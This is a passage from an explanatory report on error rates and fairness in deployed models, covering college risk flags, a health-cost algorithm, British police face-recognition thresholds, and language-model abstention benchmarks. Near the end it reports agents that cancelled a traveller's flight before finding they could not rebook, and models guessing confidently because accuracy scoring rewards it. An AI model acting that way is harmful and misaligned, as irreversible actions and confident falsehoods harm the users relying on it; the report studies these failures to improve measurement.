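| None | Women / men | 56.1% / 40.6% | 3.4% / 6.9% |
| Modification with bias scores | Women / men | 83.7% / 73.4% | 0.2% / 0.5% |

Struggling international students fared worst under bias mitigation. The model was already missing more than half of them. The method treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one and gave 706 of its members a more favourable prediction, which here meant removing the flags that marked them as needing help. This made struggling students in the group less likely to get help.

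Modification with bias scores nearly closed the gap between successful women and successful men by flagging hardly anyone, so it missed many struggling students of both sexes. Group-balanced conformal prediction flagged about half of the students in each group. It missed far fewer struggling students, but a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors would have to give each advisor about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

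Two other methods changed almost nothing. The sixth, reject option, also favoured international students because they were the smaller group. When the researchers set it to favour the group with more flags instead, the gap in flag rates narrowed from about 16 points to 8.6, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%.

These results are weak evidence of how often real colleges make things worse, because they come from one college and a substitute model, and because the researchers chose to use group size to identify disadvantage when they implemented two of the methods. In the four public programmes, Rodolfa and colleagues first decided which mistake mattered, failing to reach someone in need, and then equalised its rate without changing the number of places. Several of the Ontario methods, by contrast, equalised something else and let the number of flags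 rise or fall. In both cases, a dashboard showing only the equalised rate would have looked better.

### When the target is a stand-in

All these comparisons take the recorded outcome as the right answer. If that outcome is a poor measure of what the operator cares about, a model can pass every subgroup test and still treat one group badly.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for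 the extra care. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients in the study had 58% more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They had fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below a white patient who is just as ill.

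Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that Black patients' share of those receiving extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if patients with the same score were equally sick, whatever their race. The estimate does not come from a hospital that made this change.

An ordinary subgroup audit would probably have missed the problem. A later analysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The bias appeared only when researchers checked the scores against a different outcome. The Ontario college's target has a similar weakness, because it counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful, along with one who fails every course.

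Evaluations of COMPAS also use a stand-in, counting arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in recorded reoffending between groups reflects policing. A study of another risk score, cited by ProPublica, suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. The error rates and precision for both groups would then be wrong by an unknown amount.

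### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome for some people, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends the money.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 210 of them reoffend, a rate of 30%. If the court had released everyone, the rate would have been 21% if none of the other 300 reoffended and 51% if all of them did. We can't tell from the released defendants where in this range the rate would have fallen, because the court presumably released those who seemed safer.

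This makes comparisons between groups harder. If judges are quicker to detain members of one group, the members they release will tend to be a more carefully selected set, and the two groups' measured error rates will describe different kinds of people. ProPublica's data come from a county that used COMPAS scores in release decisions, so the scores influenced whose outcomes the reporters could observe. ProPublica accounted for time in jail when it measured how long each person had been free, but that doesn't show what detained people would have done if released.

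San Jose's housing inspectors have the same problem because they record violations only in buildings they visit. A four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed that the model's predictions were accurate. Inspecting high-scoring buildings shows how many flags are right, but inspectors would also need to visit a random sample of low-scoring buildings to estimate how many dangerous ones the model misses. A court can't experiment so freely with detention, though it could compare judges who differ in how readily they release similar defendants.

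Help can also hide what would have happened without it. If an advisor helps a struggling student succeed, the college records a success, and the flag that prompted the advisor's call looks like a false alarm. McConvey and colleagues had no record of which students had received help, so they couldn't correct for this.

### When annotators disagree

For many tasks, no later event reveals the right answer. Developers ask several people whether a comment is abusive, for instance, and treat the majority's view as correct. A model's score then measures how well it agrees with the majority.

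Suppose five annotators label each of 100 comments. They agree unanimously on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A model that always matches the majority scores 100% against the majority label. Against a randomly chosen annotator, it scores 84% on average, because it agrees on all of the 60 comments but only three-fifths of the 40. No model that gives one answer per comment could average higher.

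Who disagrees matters as much as how many people do. If the two dissenters are always from the same minority, the model is wrong 40% of the time by that minority's standards and never by anyone else's. Neither the 100% accuracy nor the 84% shows this difference.

Gordon and colleagues (2021) developed a method for taking disagreement among annotators into account in a model's score. They tried it on three social computing tasks and two classic machine-learning tasks, and found that it could reduce reported performance drastically, according to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a paper on how people perceive classification mistakes. Hiring more annotators doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* also cites research in which the level of disagreement usually stayed the same however many people labelled an item, as one would expect if people hold different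 views rather than making careless mistakes. A developer then has to decide whose view the model should follow, or report how often it agrees with each group of annotators.

### Small, overlapping and unrecorded groups

Subgroup figures can also mislead, most obviously when a group is small. The number of real positives limits the precision of a true positive rate, and that number can be tiny even in a fairly large group. In the screening example with a prevalence of 2%, a group of 1,000 people contains about 20 cases. If the model finds 16 of them, its true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A ten-point gap between two such groups could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to error rates by ethnic group in police face searches.

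The Ontario study had 154 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, 42 of them in the test set. Of those 42, 18 were successful, and the unadjusted model wrongly flagged 6 of those 18, or a third, compared with 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. The difference is too large to dismiss, but with only 18 students, one more or one fewer wrong flag would change the rate by almost six points. The category also combines non-binary students with people who left the question blank, so it is hard to know which group the rate describes.

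Choosing a separate model for each group is also risky when a group is small. Rodolfa and colleagues tried this in Kansas, where Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population studied. A model that happened to do well on a few Hispanic cases in one period often did worse in the next, and the method selected too few Hispanic people. It became competitive with a single model only when the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%.

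Checking one characteristic at a time can miss differences between groups defined by two. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and its error rates are 20%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The error rate is then 15% for Black people, white people, women and men alike. Separate audits by race and sex would show equal error rates, even though the model makes twice as many errors for Black women as for Black men. All six methods in the Ontario study adjusted for only one characteristic at a time.

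Reporting results for every combination of groups soon leaves too few cases in each to measure performance reliably. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. Among the 10,000 people in the screening example, that leaves an average of five real cases in each. An auditor therefore has to choose which combinations to examine, preferably before seeing the results, and collect extra data on them.

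Many organisations don't know which groups their users belong to, and a duty to disclose subgroup error rates doesn't by itself give them that information. At the Ontario college, fewer than half of the records showed whether a student was the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues could not compare error rates on that basis. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. These members volunteered the information and may not resemble the rest.

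LinkedIn therefore uses census tables to estimate, from a member's surname and location, the probability that they belong to each group. A member with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the average for Black members. To protect privacy, the system encrypts the estimates, deletes them after use and reveals only group totals.

Such estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true error rates of 20% and 5%. For half of the people, the estimated probability of belonging to the first group is 80%, and for the other half it is 20%. Even if these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the weighted averages are 15.2% and 9.8%, a gap of 5.4 points instead of 15, because each average includes many people from the other group. Osoba and colleagues list biased results among the known limitations of the method, along with its narrow set of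 categories. An analyst can correct for the mixing with further assumptions, but a small measured gap is weak evidence of equal treatment when the group labels are guesses.

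## Thresholds and error rates in British police face searches

Police in the United Kingdom use face recognition software to look for suspects among custody photographs, the pictures officers take of people they detain. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of them, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a CCTV camera or a phone. Cognitec's software compares it with the stored photographs, scores each one for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones. A trained operator examines these candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any that the operator accepts. Police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, so they are supposed to find other support for it before they act.

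The software can fail in two ways. If the person in the picture is in the database, it may not return their photograph, and the police lose a lead. If the person is not in the database, it may return someone else, who then risks becoming a suspect. The software scores how alike two faces are, and the face-match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Raising the threshold makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. Like Epic's sepsis scores, these scores are not probabilities, so the police need measured error rates to choose a threshold.

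### The laboratory test

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, to test face searches. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, to search about 180,000 reference images. Nearly all of these were real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. In 3,513 searches, the reference images included another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 they did not, so any candidate the search returned was wrong.

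Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%). But it also returns candidates for every search, even when the right person is absent. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Face-match threshold | Right person returned, when present | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent | Finds per 10,000 searches | False leads per 10,000 searches |
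|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 4,595 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 4,870 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4,950 | 135 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 4,975 | 655 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 4,990 | 1,630 |

The two percentages are the laboratory's true and false positive identification rates. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, using an invented assumption that half of the people the police search for are in the database. A false lead is a search that returns at least one wrong person when the person sought is not in the database.

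Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 275 finds and only 10 false leads. From 0.85 to 0.80, each extra find comes with about 1.6 extra false leads. That ratio rises to about 21 for the step from 0.80 to 0.75, and to 65 for the step to 0.70. A force that prefers 0.75 to 0.80 therefore acts as if missing a match were worse than about 21 false leads. The figure of 21 depends heavily on the invented share of people sought who are in the database. If only one in ten were, it would be about 187.

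Real searches are harder than the ones in the test. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and few CCTV pictures are that good. The laboratory warns that a change in image quality may require a different threshold.

The real database is also about 105 times as large as the test set, which gives each search many more chances to match a lookalike. If every added photograph carried the same independent risk of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% would grow to about 19%, and one of 2.7% to about 94%. This calculation is crude, because false matches cluster on certain faces and the real database contains a different mix of people. But it does show that the test's false positive rates can't be taken as the rates in police use.

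### Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age

The overall rates conceal large differences between groups. In this table, the group is that of the person in the submitted picture.

| | Wrong person returned at 0.80 | Wrong person returned at 0.70 | Right person returned at 0.90 | Right person returned at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 11.6% | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 43.7% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
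| Black | 5.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% | 99.2% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% | 98.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% | 98.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, finds are almost equally common in every group, but false positives are far more common in searches for Black women than in searches for white people. A report that gave only the last column would hide this difference and make the system look fair. If half of the people sought are in the database, 10,000 searches for white people produce 2 false leads, and 10,000 searches for Black women produce 495. If only one in ten is in the database, the searches for white people produce 987 finds and about 4 false leads. The searches for Black women produce 994 finds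 and 891 false leads, so an officer who receives a candidate from one of them has little reason to trust it.

The figure for Black people is itself an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The false positive rate at 0.80 also varied by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

The test included only 60 Black women, and the laboratory's standard error gives a range of about 5% to 15% for their false positive rate. For white people, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had caused all the false positives. The gap is therefore real, but the ratio between the two rates is imprecise. A ratio of 100 to 1 could easily have been 50 to 1 or 200 to 1 with different volunteers.

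Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false positive in the test but opens a racial gap in missed matches instead. The software then misses 13% of Black people who are in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people, and all of these differences are statistically significant. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, which harms its victim, while a false match harms someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

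The threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these images. The software found the right person in about 97% of searches for both Black and white people, and the highest false positive rate was 1.2%, for Black women. The laboratory did not consider the differences in false positives at that setting statistically significant.

### Whose photographs come up

Only people whose photographs are already in the database can be falsely matched. The laboratory therefore also counted how often the software wrongly returned a photograph from each group as the top candidate. It first used submitted pictures with equal numbers of people from each group, then weighted the groups by arrest numbers in England and Wales. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.70, next to each group's share of those arrests.

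| | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, equal mix | Share of wrong top candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes from results like these that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the candidate lists. White men go from the least common wrong candidates to the most common because police look for so many of them. But the first column shows how much bias remains. Black women make up 1% of the people sought and 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men make up 69% of the people sought and 29% of the wrong candidates.

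The overall false positive rate also depends on the demographic mix of the searches. Weighting the group rates at the 0.80 threshold by arrests gives an overall rate of roughly 0.6% instead of 2.7%, although the software, the threshold and the chance of a false positive in a search for a Black woman are all unchanged.

The laboratory did not test whether officers catch the software's mistakes. The government's case for the system relies on their doing so, since *Summary* describes visual checks by two people as the safeguard against bias. Officers probably reject many wrong candidates, but the laboratory did not measure how many, or whether officers do this equally well for every group. A wrong candidate with a high similarity score is also likely to look much like the suspect.

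### A higher threshold for one month

According to internal documents cited in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a laboratory review had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The public did not find out until more than a year later. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

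The Council acknowledged in its documents that the change made the system fairer, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use. The Council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the Council had not reversed the change lightly and had done so to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The Council also reissued its training and guidance, and the lead was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias.

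Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and said wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people concerned.

This argument can't be settled from the figures of 56% and 14%, because they include both right and wrong possible matches. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold left about 10,500 more searches without a possible match. If most of the lost matches were right, the police lost thousands of real leads, but if most were wrong, the change worked as intended. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 in 100 true matches. The loss in practice was probably larger, since a blurred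 picture of the right person scores lower than a sharp one. The police could have estimated how many real leads they lost by checking a sample of the lost matches.

Scottish figures suggest that most possible matches produce no useful lead. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the same database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%). If 56% of those searches returned a possible match, only about one in 37 of those with a possible match produced a positive match or lead. Poor record-keeping could explain some of the difference, and a correct match may add nothing if officers already know who the person is. Still, a fall in possible matches is a bad measure of how many criminals the police failed to find.

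The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. *Summary* puts the chance of returning a true match "at the operational setting used by police" at over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate passes 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police threshold is in that range. At those thresholds, the false positive rate is at least 2.7% overall and 9.9% for Black women. *Summary* gives no false positive rates. It says only that, at the police setting, the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

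### Who knew about the bias

Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the same month as the reversal, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published an updated version on 4 December 2025.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only the week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In a statement, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee local forces, called the safeguards inadequate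 and attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Wilding and Boffey point out, nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match, and someone the police question and release may never learn that software suggested their name.

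### Live cameras and a tiny percentage

The database search uses pictures taken earlier, while live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition in March 2026. Supporters can quote extremely low error rates for these cameras, largely because of the denominator they use.

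Suppose cameras scan 3.3 million faces and raise 2,000 alerts, 10 of which are false. The chance that a passer-by will trigger a false alert is 0.0003% (10 in 3.3 million), which matters to someone deciding whether to walk down the street. The chance that an alert is wrong is 0.5% (10 in 2,000), which matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. The first figure would be tiny for almost any usable system, because almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the watchlist or looks like someone who is.

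The database search would look just as good by this method. Each search in the laboratory test compared one face with about 180,000 others. If we count one wrong candidate for each search that produced a false positive, the false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.000015% of comparisons, and the 9.9% rate for Black women becomes 0.000055%.

In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police announced that cameras had scanned almost half a million people and issued "just one false alert", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. That is 0.0002% of the faces scanned. The cameras led to 173 arrests, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If each arrest followed a separate alert, there were at least 174 alerts, and at most about 0.6% of them were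 false. That is still a very good result, and far better than the database search is likely to achieve. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, cautioned that the police had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the count.

Neither percentage includes the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. The official data in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* include a deployment at the port of Holyhead in Wales, where a camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days against a watchlist of 1,942 people. It raised no alerts, and its incorrect alert rate is listed as 0, but a system unable to recognise anyone would have had the same result. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed the camera. Testing whether it could have recognised them would require adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past it.

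The Holyhead table gives its threshold, 0.64, but the police have not published the threshold for the national database. Even if they had, the two numbers would not be comparable, because different algorithms produce scores on different scales. Live cameras also raise concerns about unequal errors. Essex Police paused its cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A false alert can also do immediate harm. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, said he was detained for 30 minutes while proving his identity after a false match, and has taken the Metropolitan Police to court.

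### The inspection and the new law

By the time the government published the laboratory's report, it had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use database searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025, the same inspectorate had pressed for more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* quotes the inspectorate's call for forces to "fully exploit" the technology and describes its recommendation that they run a search before closing an investigation.

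The inspectorate's findings in 2026 were much more critical. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises them. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a match and did too few further checks. They did not always record their searches, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

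These failures undermine police chiefs' reassurance about the lower threshold. The chiefs restored that threshold because forces wanted more investigative leads, and the Council's lead was confident that the existing safeguards protected the public from the bias. Officers' checks are central to those safeguards, but inspectors found that some officers had not checked properly. Where officers left no record, nobody can count the people who came under suspicion because of a false match. Keeping a photograph too long also exposes someone to a risk that should have ended, since only people in the database can be falsely matched.

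Better pictures, a larger database or a lower threshold could have caused the rise from 56% to 74%. Without knowing the threshold and the number of correct matches, readers can't tell whether the police are finding more suspects or getting more false matches.

The data protection regulator reached similar conclusions about record-keeping and oversight. It audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of stored images.

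On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. Its plans include a requirement for independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and an independent watchdog that could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

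William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office is one of those bodies, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. Parliament had not yet received the bill when he wrote on 17 November.

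The government's other remedy is a new algorithm for the database. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to come into operation in 2026, but by November 2026 the department said forces could start to introduce it "from next year". The department described the algorithm as highly accurate and "without bias".

*Summary* had made a narrower claim, that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. The difference matters because the old algorithm also showed no significant variation in false positives at 0.85, but police ran it at a lower threshold, where the variation was significant. A test for bias will protect people only if it covers the threshold police use, on pictures like theirs and a database of similar size. It will offer little protection if forces can later lower the threshold without a new test, as they did in 2024.

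## How language-model benchmarks count wrong, missing and inconsistent answers

Researchers say a language model abstains when it replies "I don't know" or asks for more information. Most benchmarks report accuracy and don't score abstentions separately, so an abstention earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

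| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs L points. Over 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The two are equal when 49L = 2, so any penalty above about 0.04 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would put up with about 25 extra wrong answers to get one extra right answer.

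A model that always says "I don't know" scores zero, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The score of o4-mini falls below zero when the penalty exceeds 0.32 points, and that of gpt-5-thinking-mini when it exceeds 0.85. With a penalty of one point, a user would be better off with the model that never answers than with either of these.

The right penalty depends on how sure the user needs the model to be. Suppose the user wants an answer only if it is more than t likely to be right. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from giving it and zero from abstaining, so it should answer when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t gives

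L = t / (1 − t)

The reasoning is the same as for a classifier's threshold. A user who requires 50% confidence before the model answers needs a wrong-answer penalty of 1. The penalty rises to 3 for 75% confidence, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. In OpenAI's comparison, the break-even penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence requirement of about 4%, so ranking the two models by accuracy suits only people who want an answer even when it is at least 96% likely to be wrong.

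Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can only help a model's score. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade answers only as right or wrong. Only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

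Kalai and colleagues think such grading helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. The errors begin earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers choose their methods and models partly by accuracy, which usually falls when a model abstains more.

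That incentive is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much hallucination it causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Accuracy was a standard headline figure throughout that period, so developers evidently respond to other pressures as well.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the prompt, as exam instructions usually do for students. With this "open rubric", the prompt might specify that a wrong answer loses three points or, equivalently, that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The model can then guess or abstain according to which should score higher.

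A test of the idea used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The aim was to find out whether a developer who looked at the scores would adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the method and then with it.

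| | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

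The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. But the method also greatly reduces errors. The error rate (the first column minus the second) falls from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The second column shows that a penalty is enough to make the method worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule mainly stops a cautious model from losing marks because it didn't know that wrong answers carried no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to answer every question, while the other three models' accuracy hardly changed. The same instruction reversed the order of two smaller models. In a new run, stating the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's went from 20.6% to 20.2%.

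The third column has no penalty for wrong answers, so abstaining can't raise the score. For that column, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains there come from this different method and don't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

Under open rubrics, the models abstained more as the required confidence rose, with one exception, but they didn't abstain enough. At requirements of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence requirement. A model that does well under open rubrics may still misjudge how cautious to be when someone asks about a drug dose without saying how harmful a mistake would be.

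### Abstaining without following the rule

A model that abstains a lot under a stated penalty may not be responding to the penalty. In November 2026, Moon tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and in some runs added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

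| | No rule | 50% required | 75% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at every stated requirement. When the requirement rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although it should have risen or at least stayed the same.

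The checkpoints were also inconsistent on individual questions. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in an answer stays fixed, it won't decline a question when 50% confidence is enough and then answer it when 90% is required. Without the added line, the checkpoints made this reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%.

To test whether the models couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, Moon supplied the probability. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, gave it the scoring rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability,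 raising the requirement from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points, even with the added line.

Another option is to have separate software decide whether the model answers. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn the response into a calibrated probability, and had the software compare that probability with the threshold. This guarantees that a stricter requirement never leads to more answers. The system answered 46% of questions at a requirement of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it clearly scored better than the "I abstain" line did. However, as with disease screening, calibration on one population may not carry over to another. When Moon calibrated the system on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it scored worse at 75% than it would have by never answering.

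These were small models answering short factual questions, and the larger models in the Nature experiment did respond to the threshold. Still, Moon's results are a good reason to distrust a single abstention rate. A developer who reports that a model "abstains 91% of the time at a 75% threshold" should also report the rates at 50% and 90%.

### When an agent stops without explaining

Abstention is harder to define for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. An agent can do damage before it replies. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a traveller's flight, found they couldn't make the new booking, and only then reported a problem.

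Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other is almost identical but has something wrong with it, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should decline it or ask a question. For tasks that change something, software checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges its final message. On a task that the agent should decline, the outcomes count as follows:

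| | Message declines or asks a question | Message does neither |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not act | Success | Failure |
| Agent acted | Failure | Failure |

An agent that stops silently therefore gets the same score as one that cancels the flight. The silent stop may leave the traveller thinking the new booking went through, which is a reason to fail it, but the traveller still has a seat. Someone choosing an agent to manage bookings would want to know how many failures were silent stops and how many were irreversible actions, just as a hospital needs missed cases and false alarms reported separately.

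The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always declines gets zero, so it can't look good the way a classifier can by flagging nobody or everybody. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

### Refusing harmless requests

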